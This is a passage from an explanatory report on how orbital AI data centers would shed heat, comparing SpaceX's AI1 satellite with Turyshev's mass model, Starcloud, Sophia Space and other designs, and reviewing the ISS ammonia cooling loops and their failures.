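The radiator temperature has a larger effect. As discussed earlier, 77°C is too hot for Rubin chips at full power. AI1's panel is estimated to be at 56°C at its average load. At that temperature, Turyshev's radiators would need an area of about 3,500 square meters and have a mass of 17.4 kilograms per kilowatt, slightly more than the arrays. The two masses are equal at about 58°C.

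However, the model may overstate the radiator mass by a factor of two. Turyshev calculates the 2,500 square meters from the heat flux of one face and counts 5 kilograms for each, without specifying whether the panels radiate from one face or both. Panels that radiate from both faces would need only half that area. If 5 kilograms is the mass of a square meter of panel, such radiators would have a mass of about 6 kilograms per kilowatt at 77°C and 9 at 56°C.

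The radiators could also outweigh the arrays if the satellite combined heavy radiators with very light arrays. Within Turyshev's ranges, radiators at 77°C weigh between 5 and 25 kilograms per kilowatt, depending on their mass per square meter. The arrays weigh between 10 and 56 kilograms per kilowatt, depending on how much power they produce per kilogram.

### Why SpaceX's figure is so much lower

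SpaceX states AI1's "vehicle efficiency" as 70 kilowatts per ton. That is about 14 kilograms per kilowatt, less than half of Turyshev's lowest total of 34. Turyshev's example of a group of 100-kilowatt satellites, which are closer to AI1's size, comes to about 49 kilograms per kilowatt, including 5 for separate satellites that relay data to the ground. AI1 would send its data through the Starlink network, so SpaceX can leave out most of those 5 kilograms.

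Turyshev's satellite and SpaceX's AI1 have similar array and radiator areas per kilowatt. Turyshev's has 5.6 square meters of array per kilowatt of computing, and AI1 has 5.0 at its average load. Turyshev's has 2.0 square meters of radiating surface per kilowatt of heat, and AI1 has 1.8 if both faces of its radiator panels emit heat. SpaceX must therefore expect to build much lighter arrays, radiators or other parts.

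SpaceX does not define vehicle efficiency, so the 70 kilowatts per ton could be average or peak power. The satellite would have a mass of about 1.7 metric tons if the figure is average power and 2.1 if it is peak power. The table below estimates the satellite's mass from Turyshev's values and Nvidia's target for the computer. The middle column uses the base values for arrays and radiators and the middle of Turyshev's ranges for the other spacecraft parts. The last column uses the lightest values throughout.

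| Part of AI1 | Middle values | Lightest values |
|---|---|---|
| Solar array, 150 kW | 1,500 kg | 910 kg |
| Radiator, 110 m² of panel | 550 kg | 220 kg |
| Battery for a 21-minute eclipse | 330 kg | 220 kg |
| Computer | 500 kg | 500 kg |
| Structure, steering, propulsion, communications, shielding | 1,300 kg | 390 kg |
| Total | 4,180 kg | 2,240 kg |
| Average power per ton | 29 kW | 54 kW |
| Peak power per ton | 36 kW | 67 kW |

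Even with the lightest values, AI1 would just miss SpaceX's figure if the computer is included. Without the computer, the satellite would have a mass of 1,740 kilograms and supply 69 kilowatts per ton on average, almost exactly what SpaceX claims. SpaceX may have left the computer out, but it could also have arrays lighter than those in Turyshev's survey or rely on a very small battery.

The mass of a ground rack also suggests that the figure excludes the computer, or at least assumes a very light one. SpaceX published the figure in June, when Musk was comparing the payload with a rack on the ground, as Tom's Hardware reported. If Kyber Galaxy has a mass of half a ton, a third that of the ground version of Vera Rubin, the ground rack has a mass of about 1.5 tons. That would be 70 to 88% of AI1's implied mass, leaving only 200 to 600 kilograms for the rest of the satellite.

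Turyshev's model also does not list the processors and circuit boards, though it includes the packaging around the computer, the cold plates and the local power distribution, at 3 to 20 kilograms per kilowatt for a 100-kilowatt satellite. Kyber Galaxy's half ton is about 4 kilograms per kilowatt at AI1's average load, so the omission can't explain much of the difference.

In both columns of the table, the array is three or four times as massive as the radiator. If each radiating face were counted separately at 5 kilograms per square meter, the radiator in the middle column would have a mass of 1,100 kilograms, still less than the array.

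### Is cooling the main obstacle?

Bill Ray, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, is one of the best-known critics of orbital data centers. heise online's *Peak insanity*, named after Gartner's description of the rush to build them, reports that Gartner fears companies will neglect the infrastructure needed on Earth. According to IBM, Gartner expects practical applications to take decades, if they come at all.

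Ray's case depends on cost as much as on cooling. The news-summary site Briefly attributes the poor economics to the price of launching hardware and the "immense technical challenges" of cooling it in a vacuum. Its summary also mentions temperature swings between 100 and 400 K (−173 to 127°C) and specialized parts, such as solar panels, that cost about 1,000 times as much as those on the ground. The swings matter less for a dawn-dusk satellite, because it has no eclipses for most of the year and its computer keeps the coolant warm. The price of solar panels concerns the power supply, and SpaceX appears to have chosen ordinary silicon cells, which is one way to reduce that price.

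Other critics focus on size and mass. Rebekah Reed, a former NASA official now at Harvard's Belfer Center, told Michigan Public (2026) that "massive radiators" and "massive solar arrays" together require very large satellites or constellations. AI1 would be wider than a Boeing 747, which supports her point, but solar arrays make up about 85% of the combined area of its arrays and radiators. Ali Hajimiri, an electrical engineer at the California Institute of Technology, objected in The Intercept (2026) to the weight of heat pipes and similar equipment.

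The World Economic Forum (2026) quantifies the objection by scaling up the cooling system of the International Space Station. The station's radiator wings have a mass of about 7 metric tons and reject 70 kilowatts of heat, which works out to 100 kilograms per kilowatt. A 1-megawatt computer would need 100 metric tons of such radiators, eight times the mass Turyshev calculates.

AI1's radiator would have a mass of only about 4.6 kilograms per kilowatt if its panels came to 5 kilograms per square meter. Most of the difference from the station comes from AI1's hotter panels, which, by the physics of thermal radiation, emit 6.6 times as much heat per square meter. The rest comes from assuming panels 3.3 times lighter per square meter, which depends on whether SpaceX can build light panels that last.

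The consulting firm BCG also expects large radiators, at roughly 400 square meters for a 100-kilowatt satellite, more than four times as much per kilowatt as AI1 would have. It says lighter radiators could reduce the area by up to 30% and two-phase loops by another 40%, to about 170 square meters if the savings multiply. The 400-square-meter figure is hard to reconcile with BCG's cost estimate. BCG estimates that getting 1 gigawatt of computing into orbit would cost about $30 billion at $1,500 per kilogram, which implies 20 kilograms per kilowatt. At 5 kilograms per square meter, the 400-square-meter radiator alone would weigh that much.

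SpaceX replies that heat "radiates freely into the vacuum of space" and that its satellites avoid the cooling constraints of data centers on Earth. Under the heading "Limiting Factors", the company discusses launch mass, sunlight and the supply of AI chips, but not cooling. In Nvidia's December release, Musk similarly tied large-scale computing in orbit to full reuse of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. This does not answer the objection about mass, because a radiator adds to the launch mass even if it uses almost no electricity.

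Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) argues in more detail that cooling is affordable. It estimates that future radiators could reject 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, compared with about 13 for radiators of the space station's generation. Thermal hardware would then account for 2 to 5% of an orbital data center's total cost, less than data centers on the ground spend on cooling over a comparable period. Forethought notes that nobody has deployed such radiators at the necessary scale, although prototype carbon panels have shown the required material properties.

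Cooling's 2 to 5% share of the total cost looks small partly because computers are so expensive. In Forethought's middle scenario, a 1-gigawatt orbital data center costs $35 billion over five years, including $25.6 billion for computing hardware. Cooling would account for about 7 to 19% of the remaining $9.4 billion, which is the part of the cost where choosing orbit can save or lose a company money.

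Turyshev's heavier radiators make up 21 to 36% of the satellite's total mass, and therefore of its launch cost. The table shows their launch cost per kilowatt of computing at $1,500 per kilogram, Forethought's estimate of today's launch price, and at the $100 per kilogram it assumes for a reusable Starship.

| | Mass per kW | Launch at $1,500/kg | Launch at $100/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar arrays | 16.9 kg | $25,400 | $1,690 |
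| Radiators | 12.5 kg | $18,800 | $1,250 |
| Rest of the spacecraft | 5 to 30 kg | $7,500 to $45,000 | $500 to $3,000 |
| Total | 34 to 59 kg | $52,000 to $89,000 | $3,400 to $5,900 |

Turyshev estimates that buildings, power equipment and cooling on the ground cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, excluding the computers. At today's prices, launching the satellite costs more than that per kilowatt, even without the cost of building it.

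Even radiators with no mass would not close the cost gap, because launching the rest of Turyshev's satellite would still cost about $33,000 to $70,000 per kilowatt at $1,500 per kilogram. Cutting the launch price to $100 per kilogram would save far more, even with the heavy radiators included. Scientific American similarly notes that radiators add significant mass but treats launch cost as the constraint on all these plans.

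Some costs that depend on mass would remain even if launches were cheap. Turyshev calculates that a satellite with a mass of 40 kilograms per kilowatt must cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch if it is to match costs on the ground. If launches cost $100 per kilogram, SpaceX would have $150 to $900 per kilogram left to build and test the arrays, radiators and rest of the satellite, before paying for communications and operations.

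## How do Nvidia's other space partners plan to cool their computers?

Of the six companies that Nvidia named in March 2026, Starcloud has gone furthest with large computers. It has run a data center GPU in orbit and plans to cool its next ones with a pumped radiator. Sophia Space wants to avoid large radiators by spreading small computers over flat tiles. Aetherflux, Axiom Space, Kepler Communications and Planet Labs do not appear to have published thermal designs.

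### Which computers the partners use

The six companies use Nvidia products ranging from boards smaller than a bank card to data center systems. A dash in the table means that no published figure or design seems to exist.

| Company | Nvidia product | Power | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | H100 in orbit, Space-1 in development | 1 kW flown, 8 kW next, 200 kW planned | Melting material, later a pumped radiator |
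| Sophia Space | Jetson Orin | about 7 to 60 W per computer | Flat tiles without pumps |
| Kepler Communications | Jetson Orin | about 7 to 60 W per computer | – |
| Aetherflux | Space-1 | – | – |
| Planet Labs | "accelerated platform", no model named | – | – |
| Axiom Space | none named | – | – |

Aetherflux wants to use Space-1 in constellations that serve as hubs for AI computing, according to Via Satellite's *Nvidia Launches New Chips for Space Missions* (2026).

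Planet Labs photographs the Earth every day and processes the images with Nvidia's hardware and AI models, partly on the ground. Its more ambitious computing project in orbit is a demonstration for Google's Project Suncatcher, which would use lasers to link satellites carrying Google's own AI processors, so the demonstration will not test the cooling of an Nvidia computer. Philip Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, told Sequoia Capital that Google is paying Planet to carry it out in 2027.

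### Why small computers are easy to cool

Kepler uses its Jetson computers to manage and route data between satellites. Suppose the largest Jetson Orin, at 60 watts, radiates its heat from one face of a satellite at 20°C, and this face absorbs 50 watts per square meter from its surroundings. The computer then needs 0.18 square meters of surface, about a 43-centimeter square. Thor, Nvidia's newer small computer, draws up to about 130 watts and needs 0.4 square meters. Many satellites have that much free surface on their bodies, so they don't need an unfolding radiator.

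A rack's surface is far too small to radiate away its heat. The ground version of Vera Rubin takes up roughly 1.4 cubic meters, and Nvidia wants to shrink Kyber Galaxy to a third of that. A cube of that size has a surface of about 3.6 square meters, which would have to be hotter than 600°C to radiate 120 kilowatts.

Small computers also make it easier to carry the heat to the surface. For a given temperature drop, the mass of a solid metal bar that conducts the heat grows with the power and with the square of the distance. The 1-meter copper bar for one Rubin GPU in the earlier example would have a mass of 2 metric tons, while a bar for a 60-watt Jetson mounted 10 centimeters from the satellite's wall would have a mass of 0.7 kilograms.

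### How Starcloud-1 cooled its H100

Starcloud launched its first satellite, the 60-kilogram Starcloud-1, in November 2025 with an H100 and four other Nvidia GPUs on board. Johnston put its power at roughly 1 kilowatt in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*. The main aim was to test whether a powerful GPU works reliably in a vacuum, under particle radiation and through repeated heating and cooling, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*. Starcloud says that in December 2025 the satellite ran a version of Google's Gemini and trained nanoGPT, a small language model from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

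Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the engineers submerged the motherboard, power systems and GPUs in a phase-change material, which absorbs heat as it melts but hardly rises in temperature. Paraffin wax, a common choice, absorbs about 200 kilojoules per kilogram, so 10 kilograms could absorb the heat of a 1-kilowatt computer for about half an hour. The satellite then has to radiate that heat before the wax can solidify and be used again. If the satellite's walls could radiate 100 watts, this would take between five and six hours.

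The material therefore only spreads the heat over a longer time. Johnston said Starcloud-1 cannot run continuously and that the company chose this design merely to prove that the hardware works. Starcloud does not seem to have published the chip temperatures, the type of material or how long each run lasts.

The power of Starcloud-1's solar array gives a rough estimate of how often its computer could run. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that the array on the next satellite, Starcloud-2, will generate 100 times as much power. If the new array produces about 8 kilowatts, the old one produces about 80 watts. With a battery to store that power, a 1-kilowatt computer could run at full power for at most about two hours a day. A quarter of a square meter of surface at 20°C could radiate the average heat.

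New Space Economy describes a different system, in which solid metal carries the H100's heat to large panels that unfold outside the satellite. Johnston's account is more credible because he runs the company that built the satellite, and because a satellite that produces so little heat on average would hardly need such panels.

By the time of the Sequoia Capital interview, the H100 had not needed a restart. This is useful evidence that a data center GPU can withstand launch and particle radiation, but not much evidence about cooling a Vera Rubin computer, which would have to shed heat as fast as it produces it.

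### The radiator on Starcloud-2

Starcloud-2 will be the company's first test of continuous cooling at high power. Liquid will flow past custom heat sinks on the GPUs and out to a radiator that unfolds in orbit. Starcloud calls it the largest "commercial deployable radiator" ever launched. Johnston said the cooling system worked in thermal vacuum chambers, which imitate the vacuum and temperatures of space. According to The American Bazaar, the satellite will carry several GPUs, including one of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, along with an Amazon server blade and a bitcoin-mining computer.

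Starcloud does not seem to have published the radiator's area or temperature. If coolant enters the computer at 45°C, as it does in a Vera Rubin rack on the ground, the earlier estimate for AI1 implies that each square meter of panel would shed about 812 watts. An 8-kilowatt satellite would then need about 10 square meters of panel, compared with the 110 planned for SpaceX's AI1.

In SpaceNews' *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites*, Johnston said Starcloud's radiator is around 10 times lighter per watt than the one on the International Space Station and around 100 times cheaper. Published figures for the station's radiators range from 77 to 100 kilograms per kilowatt, so Starcloud's should weigh 8 to 10 kilograms per kilowatt, or at most 80 kilograms for the whole satellite. Johnston's claim is fairly modest, since Forethought expects future radiators to need only about 3 to 6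 kilograms per kilowatt. A hotter panel alone could account for much of the improvement over the station's radiators.

The flight will also be relevant to the NVL4, the smaller version of Kyber Galaxy, because Starcloud-2's 8 kilowatts fall between two estimates of the NVL4's power. A computer with four of the 72 GPUs would draw about 12.6 kilowatts if it used an eighteenth of a full ground rack's power, or 6.7 kilowatts at the lower power that AI1 can supply.

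In July 2025, Starcloud expected the satellite to be fully operational by 2026, but the launch has slipped. By August 2026, the company had booked two Starcloud-2 satellites on shared launches in 2027, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book*.

Starcloud is also developing the Space-1 module with Nvidia and hopes to fly it in late 2028, The Next Web reported. As of August, the module had not yet been manufactured. Starcloud's engineers were still working out, among other questions, how hot the chip would run, which determines the size of the radiator.

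### From 8 to 200 kilowatts

Starcloud-3, the satellite meant to compete with data centers on the ground, would have 25 times the power of Starcloud-2. Johnston says it would have 200 kilowatts of power and a mass of about three tons, and he wants to launch 50 at a time on SpaceX's Starship. He told McKinsey that it might fly in 2028 but could slip to 2029 or 2030. Its solar panels would cover several tennis courts. At the 250 watts per square meter reported for AI1's panels, 200 kilowatts would require 800 square meters, or about three courts.

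Johnston called the step from Starcloud-2 to Starcloud-3 "pretty simple", although he also said that the heat problem takes up about 70% of his engineers' time. A larger radiator can work at the same heat flux and temperatures, which supports his view. But the radiator and solar array together would still be too heavy for the three-ton satellite. At 8 to 10 kilograms per kilowatt, the radiator would weigh 1.5 to 2 tons. A 200-kilowatt solar array would add another 2 tons at Turyshev's base value of 100 watts per kilogram. Starcloud needs a radiator considerably lighter than the one it is about to test, a much lighter array, or both.

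Debris is also more likely to hit a larger radiator. If Starcloud-2's radiator had a 2% chance of a puncture during its mission, one with 25 times the area would have about a 40% chance, assuming the same orbit, mission length and wall thickness. Starcloud-3 would need separate loops or valves that Starcloud-2 could do without.

Starcloud has changed its thinking about radiator temperature. Its 2024 white paper, *Why we should train AI in space*, assumed radiators at 20°C. At that temperature, Starcloud-3 would need about 306 square meters of panel, given an emissivity of 0.9 and 100 watts absorbed per square meter. At 56°C, the temperature estimated for AI1, it would need about 183 square meters.

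Johnston now wants to run radiators "as hot as possible". He gave the example of a heat pump that takes in 60°C liquid from the chips and heats a radiator to 100°C. With the same losses as in the earlier examples and a compressor that uses twice the theoretical minimum power, removing 200 kilowatts takes 157 square meters of panel instead of 215. But the compressor would draw 48 kilowatts, which would require another 190 square meters of solar array. At Turyshev's values, the smaller radiator saves about 290 kilograms and the larger array adds about 480, not counting the heat pump.

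Starcloud's *Orbital Debris Assessment Report (ODAR)*, filed with the FCC for its planned constellation of 88,000 satellites, gives some details of the coolant. Several pumps would circulate liquid at less than 2 atmospheres. This rules out ammonia, which needs about 20 bar to stay liquid at 50°C. Starcloud also told the FCC that the satellites would contain liquids that persist as droplets if they leak. Pure water would evaporate, or freeze and gradually turn to vapor, so the coolant is more likely to be an oil or a mixture containing glycol, perhaps similar to the one in Nvidia's ground racks.

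The coolant will have to withstand cold. According to the filing, the small batteries will power essential systems during "rare eclipses" but will not be connected to the main computer. The chips would therefore produce no heat during an eclipse, which can last up to about 16 minutes in a dawn-dusk orbit at 850 kilometers, the highest altitude in the filing. In the earlier example for AI1, the loop cooled from 56°C to freezing in about 14 minutes with only its pumps running.

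### Sophia Space's flat tiles

Sophia Space combines solar cells, chips and a radiating surface in flat modules called TILEs. Heat spreads through each module and radiates from its surface, without pumps or a separate radiator. Rob DeMillo, the company's chief executive, called the platforms "modular, passively cooled" in Nvidia's release. According to *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, the company's operating system can manage an array of up to 2,500 tiles.

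Passive cooling is plausible with the Jetson Orin that Sophia Space uses. If a 60-watt Jetson sat in the middle of a square meter of aluminum 2 millimeters thick, the edge of the sheet would be about 45°C cooler than the area under the chip. The Jetson could tolerate this large difference because a panel with so little heat to shed would be cold. A more powerful chip would need a better heat spreader, such as a vapor chamber.

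Sophia Space does not seem to have published a tile's power. If each tile covered a square meter and supplied about 370 watts, the figure the integrated-panel study uses for its own panels, an array of 2,500 tiles would supply about 0.9 megawatts. The company's patent describes a far larger system that would perform 600 quintillion operations a second at 100 megawatts. On the same assumptions, that system would need about 270,000 tiles, or more than a hundred arrays.

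The patent's figures work out to 6 trillion operations per joule, which is realistic for small chips, since the largest Jetson Orin reaches 4.6 trillion at its peak. The claim that 92% of the power reaches the computers, compared with 50 to 60% on the ground, is less convincing, because large modern data centers on the ground also deliver about 90%. The planned service life is 30 years, but Starcloud expects its chips to wear out or become outdated after five or six.

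### Using the back of the solar array

The integrated-panel study applies the same idea to much more powerful chips. It can work because a solar array already radiates all the sunlight it absorbs, except for the part it converts to electricity. If chips on the same panel turn that electricity back into heat, the panel has to radiate that heat too. If the panel absorbs 82% of sunlight, as the study assumes, plus a little infrared from the Earth, it has to radiate about 1,140 watts per square meter. With an emissivity of 0.9 on both faces, it would settle at about 52°C.

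The study proposes to keep the chips cooler than that by separating the hot front from the back with a 4-millimeter vacuum gap. The solar cells in front radiate their own heat toward the Sun. The chips sit behind the gap on a vapor chamber whose back faces away from the Sun. The target of 370 watts per square meter at 20 to 30°C requires near-ideal insulation and expensive gallium arsenide cells. The cheaper cells that the authors prefer cannot tolerate such a hot front, so some of their heat must leak through the gap. In this version, the back radiates 460 watts per square meter at 35°C, the cells run at 66°C and the chip junctions at 41°C.

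Each panel is 1.7 meters square and 6.4 millimeters thick, and supplies 1 kilowatt to a computer of only 7 by 20 centimeters. Metal alone could not spread that much heat. In an aluminum sheet 2 millimeters thick, the temperature would have to drop by more than 800°C between the computer and the edge. The estimated drop for the vapor chamber is about 5°C, but a detailed simulation still has to confirm this.

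About 16,600 such panels would form a satellite 20 meters wide and 2.2 kilometers long that supplies 16 megawatts. It would have a mass of 150 tons, or about 9 kilograms per kilowatt, compared with 14 for SpaceX's AI1. The design saves mass mainly by using the radiator to support the solar cells, which then need no structure of their own. The satellite would fit into one Starship, and argon gas would unroll it by inflating tubes along the panels.

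The figure assumes custom versions of every component, including solar cells that still need testing under particle radiation. The authors consider twisting and bending the greatest structural risk for such a long, flexible array.

The study's own comparison does not clearly favor the panels over a separate radiator:

| | Integrated panel | Separate radiator at 45°C | Separate radiator at 80°C |
|---|---|---|---|
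| Chip junctions | 41°C | 90°C | 105°C |
| Radiator area compared with solar array | 100% | 41% | 27% |
| Computing power per square meter of array, adjusted for chip efficiency | 384 W | 408 W | 317 W |

The panels do better than the design with an 80°C radiator because cooler chips use less energy per token. But the design with a 45°C radiator does 6% better than the panels, because its solar cells can radiate from both faces and convert more sunlight at their lower temperature. The panels' radiator weighs 2.4 kilograms per square meter of array. A separate radiator would be no heavier if its own panels weighed 5.9 kilograms per square meter or less, and Turyshev's base value is 5. The case for the integrated design therefore depends on its lighter solar array and lack of pumps.

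Eclipses would be a problem for the thin panels. The study assumes continuous sunlight at 1,000 kilometers, but a dawn-dusk orbit at that altitude has seasonal eclipses of up to 13 minutes. Given the masses in the study, the back of an unpowered panel would cool from 35°C to 0°C in about four minutes, and the water in the vapor chamber would freeze solid about four minutes later. Some copper heat pipes survive repeated freezing if the wick holds all the water. The designers would have to show that a large, thin chamber can do the same, or add batteries.

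The chamber's aluminum wall is a quarter of a millimeter thick, so at orbital speed a dust grain about a tenth of a millimeter across can pierce it and let the water escape. The design would route computing work around a failed panel, but the paper does not appear to include an estimate of how many panels would fail each year.

### Two kilowatts at a time

*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* divides the computer into larger pieces. Thousands of nodes would hang along a tether that points toward the Earth. Gravity pulls more strongly on the lower end, and the upper end tends to swing outward, so the chain stays taut without a rigid frame. Each node has two round solar panels, 3 meters across, that supply about 2 kilowatts. With nodes 5 meters apart, a 2-megawatt chain would be about 5 kilometers long.

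Small pumps in each node move water from the chips to a radiator of about 2 by 3 meters. The water also runs through an aluminum housing around the electronics, where it helps stop particle radiation and small debris. The nodes would orbit at about 1,600 kilometers to avoid eclipses, so that sunlight and the computer's heat keep the water from freezing. If a computer fails, its water could still freeze, but the chain would lose only one node in a thousand.

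The estimated masses look optimistic. A node would have a total mass of 9 to 10 kilograms. The radiator would account for 5 kilograms, or about 0.8 kilograms per square meter, which is a sixth of Turyshev's base value. The solar panels would take another 2 kilograms, leaving about 3 kilograms for the chips, pumps, water and housing. The shield is about 20 millimeters thick, and even pure water that thick has a mass of 20 kilograms per square meter. Three kilograms of it would cover a box of roughly 20 by 20 by 9 centimeters, with nothing left for the computer inside.

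Pump failures would also affect the chain, with its thousand pumps, differently from AI1, with its few large ones. If each pump had a 10% chance of failing in five years, the chain would probably lose about a tenth of its capacity. A central satellite with two pumps that were equally likely to fail, either of which could cool the whole satellite, would have a 1% chance of losing all its cooling if the failures were independent. The chain would lose more computing power on average but would almost never lose all of it.

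### What happens to the links between GPUs

A central computer can keep its GPUs close together, but its satellite has to move a lot of heat to a distant radiator. The distributed designs don't have to move heat far, but they have to move data over longer distances.

| | Central computer (AI1) | Tethered nodes | Integrated panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from each computer | about 120 kW | 2 kW | 1 kW |
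| Cooling | Large pumped loops | A small pumped loop in each node | Vapor chambers, no pumps |
| Links | NVLink among 72 GPUs | Optical fiber between nodes | Copper wires to neighboring panels |
| Loss from one leak | One loop, perhaps half the cooling | One node | One panel |

With NVLink, each Rubin GPU can send 1.8 terabytes a second and receive as much, and switches let it reach any of the other 71 GPUs at that speed. In the integrated-panel design, a panel can send 100 gigabytes a second to each of its four neighbors. The total, 400 gigabytes a second, is less than a quarter of the NVLink speed, and data for a distant panel has to pass through the panels in between.

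The slower links matter less if each group of chips handles one part of an AI model. In the paper's example, a model with 128 layers runs on 512 panels, four for each layer. Results pass from group to group as on an assembly line, so each group can work on a different user's request. By the paper's estimate, this needs only about 15 of the 100 gigabytes a second available and gives each of 256 users 553 tokens a second. A full satellite could hold 31 such sets of 512 panels.

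Faster links would mainly speed up individual answers. In another of the study's examples, 16 panels serve 32 users at 672 tokens a second each. If four panels at a time share the work on each layer, each user gets 2,688 tokens a second, but the system can serve only eight users at once. The total output is the same, although the authors describe the second arrangement as having four times the throughput.

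The tethered design avoids most communication by giving each node a complete model of about 10 gigabytes. This suits small models, but the integrated-panel study puts the largest at about 2 terabytes, 200 times as much. Neither design is meant for training large models, because the GPUs would have to exchange too much data too often. Starcloud also plans to use its satellites for inference. It has ordered laser terminals that carry up to 25 gigabits a second between satellites, according to The Next Web. A Rubin GPU's NVLink connection is several hundred times faster, so a model has to fit on one satellite to run at a useful speed.

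Spreading a Vera Rubin NVL72 over integrated panels would defeat much of its purpose. A single Rubin GPU at 1,800 watts would need 4.9 square meters of panel, more than the paper's practical limit of 4 square meters. A whole rack at 227 kilowatts would need about 610 square meters, a square nearly 25 meters on a side. Fast copper links work over only a couple of meters, so a partner that wants all 72 GPUs to act as one computer has to keep them together and pump their heat to a radiator.

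## How have large liquid-cooled radiators performed in orbit?

Most experience with large liquid-cooled radiators in orbit comes from the International Space Station, whose main ammonia loops have run since December 2006. They still work, but astronauts have had to replace failed pumps. The station's radiators are larger and much colder than those SpaceX plans for its AI1 satellite.

### The station's ammonia loops

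Water collects the heat inside the International Space Station's US, European and Japanese modules. Heat exchangers outside the modules pass the heat to two separate loops of liquid ammonia, which is too toxic to pipe through the cabin. According to NASA's *Active Thermal Control System (ATCS) Overview* (2021), each loop can reject 35 kilowatts. Its single pump moves about a kilogram of ammonia a second and supplies it at 2.8°C. At full load the ammonia returns at roughly 10°C.

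Each loop has three radiators. Each radiator has a mass of 1.1 metric tons and unfolds into a row of eight white panels that is 23.3 meters long and 3.4 meters wide. The ammonia flows through 22 thin tubes in each panel. A rotary joint can turn the radiators edge-on to the Sun in daylight and face-on to the Earth in shadow, where Earth's infrared radiation helps keep the ammonia from freezing. The control software has a target of −40°C at the radiator outlet, and a valve mixes this cold ammonia with warm ammonia that has bypassed the radiators. At these temperatures, about a seventh of the flow has to pass through the panels.

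However, controllers usually park the radiators at a fixed angle instead of having them follow the Sun, according to *ISS Radiator Face Sheet Anomaly Investigation and Return to Function* by NASA engineers Rodriguez and Morton (2026). This reduces wear on the joint and contamination of the coating. Controllers use automatic tracking mainly in emergencies, such as the loss of a cooling loop.

### Why AI1's panels would reject eight times as much heat

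The station's radiators reject 70 kilowatts from 422 square meters, or 166 watts per square meter of panel, according to figures Tom's Hardware credits to SemiAnalysis. NASA's dimensions for the six radiators give 475 square meters, or 147 watts per square meter. The smaller area probably leaves out hinges and gaps between panels. At its peak of 150 kilowatts, AI1 would have to reject 1,364 watts per square meter, about eight times the station's rate by SemiAnalysis's figures.

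The temperature difference accounts for a factor of about three. The table uses −15°C for the station's panels, which is halfway between the ammonia's inlet and outlet temperatures, and the earlier estimate for AI1. Both have an emissivity of 0.9.

| Per square meter of panel | Station | AI1 at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Panel temperature | −15°C | 73°C |
| Heat emitted by both faces | 453 W | 1,464 W |
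| Absorbed heat, other losses and margin | 287 W | 100 W |
| Heat rejected | 166 W | 1,364 W |

The third row accounts for the remaining factor of 2.5. Modules and solar arrays block part of the station radiators' view of space and warm them. The Sun's angle to the station's orbit also varies widely over the year, and the 70-kilowatt rating must allow for unfavorable conditions. The AI1 estimate assumes panels edge-on to the Sun and the Earth, with a clear view of space and no spare capacity.

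Heat rejection per square meter also depends on whether the figure is a maximum or an average. The 70 kilowatts exclude the station's four smaller radiators, which cool its solar power equipment. Each measures about 42 square meters and can reject up to 14 kilowatts, or 330 watts per square meter, but NASA's average figure for the attached cooling system is only 6 kilowatts, or 141 watts per square meter. The main loops also do not use their full radiator area. Each of their radiators has two separate sets of tubes, and only nine of the 12 sets currently contain ammonia.

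### Failures and repairs

| Date | What failed | Remedy | Work outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | Outer sheet of a station radiator panel peeled off | Controllers shut off and emptied the radiator, then refilled it in January 2025 | None |
| July 2010 | Pump in the station's loop A | Astronauts installed a spare | Three spacewalks |
| 2011 to 2017 | Slow ammonia leak in loop B | Controllers shut off one radiator | Inspection in 2017, removal of two hoses in 2018 |
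| May 2013 | Ammonia leak in a solar power cooling loop | Astronauts replaced a pump unit | One spacewalk |
| December 2013 | Flow control valve in loop A's pump unit | Astronauts replaced the unit | Two spacewalks |
| December 2022 | Radiator loop of the Soyuz MS-22 crew capsule | Russia sent a replacement capsule | No repair |
| October 2023 | Backup radiator on the Russian Nauka module | Cosmonauts shut it off | One spacewalk |

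The peeled panel probably began with a tiny flaw in a tube. Gas leaked into the honeycomb between the panel's two outer sheets and could not escape. One sheet then tore off, either by itself or after a small impact. In a ground test on a section of a spare panel, the honeycomb started to break at 1.4 to 2.8 bar. Rodriguez and Morton report that 9 grams of nitrogen would have been enough to cause the damage. They recommend honeycomb with holes, which would let leaked gas escape into space.

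The 2010 pump failure was more urgent. The station had to rely on one cooling loop for 17 days, with many experiments on standby, according to Bruckner and Manco's *ISS Ammonia Pump Failure, Recovery, and Lesson Learned*. Frozen ammonia jammed the pipe couplings, and replacing the pump took more than 25 hours of spacewalks. On the ground, engineers found that the pump's bearings were badly worn. A jet of ammonia meant to lubricate the rear bearing had pushed the shaft to one side. This force grew rapidly with pump speed, so NASA limited the remaining pumps to 12,500 revolutions per minute, down from as many as 14,700.

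An ammonia leak in the International Space Station's cooling loop B grew from less than the 3.2 kilograms a year that NASA allows to 46 kilograms a year. *The International Space Station (ISS) Port 1 (P1) External Active Thermal Control* (Cowan, Bond and Metcalf, 2019) describes how controllers found the leak with a gas sensor on the station's robotic arm. An astronaut's camera then recorded white flakes of ammonia coming from one of two flexible hoses. Most of the ammonia had escaped through a pair of seals in a hose connector. *Coolant Leak from ISS External Active Thermal Control System (EATCS)* (Cowan and Bond, 2022) gives the probable cause as defective seals and peeling metal plating beneath them, made worse by repeated heating and cooling. By 2022 a similar leak was growing in loop A.

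On May 9, 2013, the space station's crew reported a leak in the solar power loop, according to Space.com's *International Space Station's Cooling System*. The loop leaked ammonia at about 450 kilograms a year, ten times the worst rate in loop B. That December, collectSPACE reported that a pump had shut down after the ammonia became too cold, which halved the station's cooling capacity.

The Russian space agency Roscosmos blamed the Soyuz leak on a micrometeoroid that made a hole less than a millimeter wide. The capsule lost its coolant, and its three crew members had to wait for a replacement to take them home. The Nauka leak left the module's main radiator working. Roscosmos does not seem to have published a firm cause for that leak.

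Controllers on the ground could stop leaks in the station's main radiators by closing valves. Astronauts had to fix the pump failures because each main loop has only one pump, and the other loop's pump cannot take over. An AI1 satellite will have nobody to install a spare, so it needs a second pump from the start. SpaceX plans redundant pumping loops.

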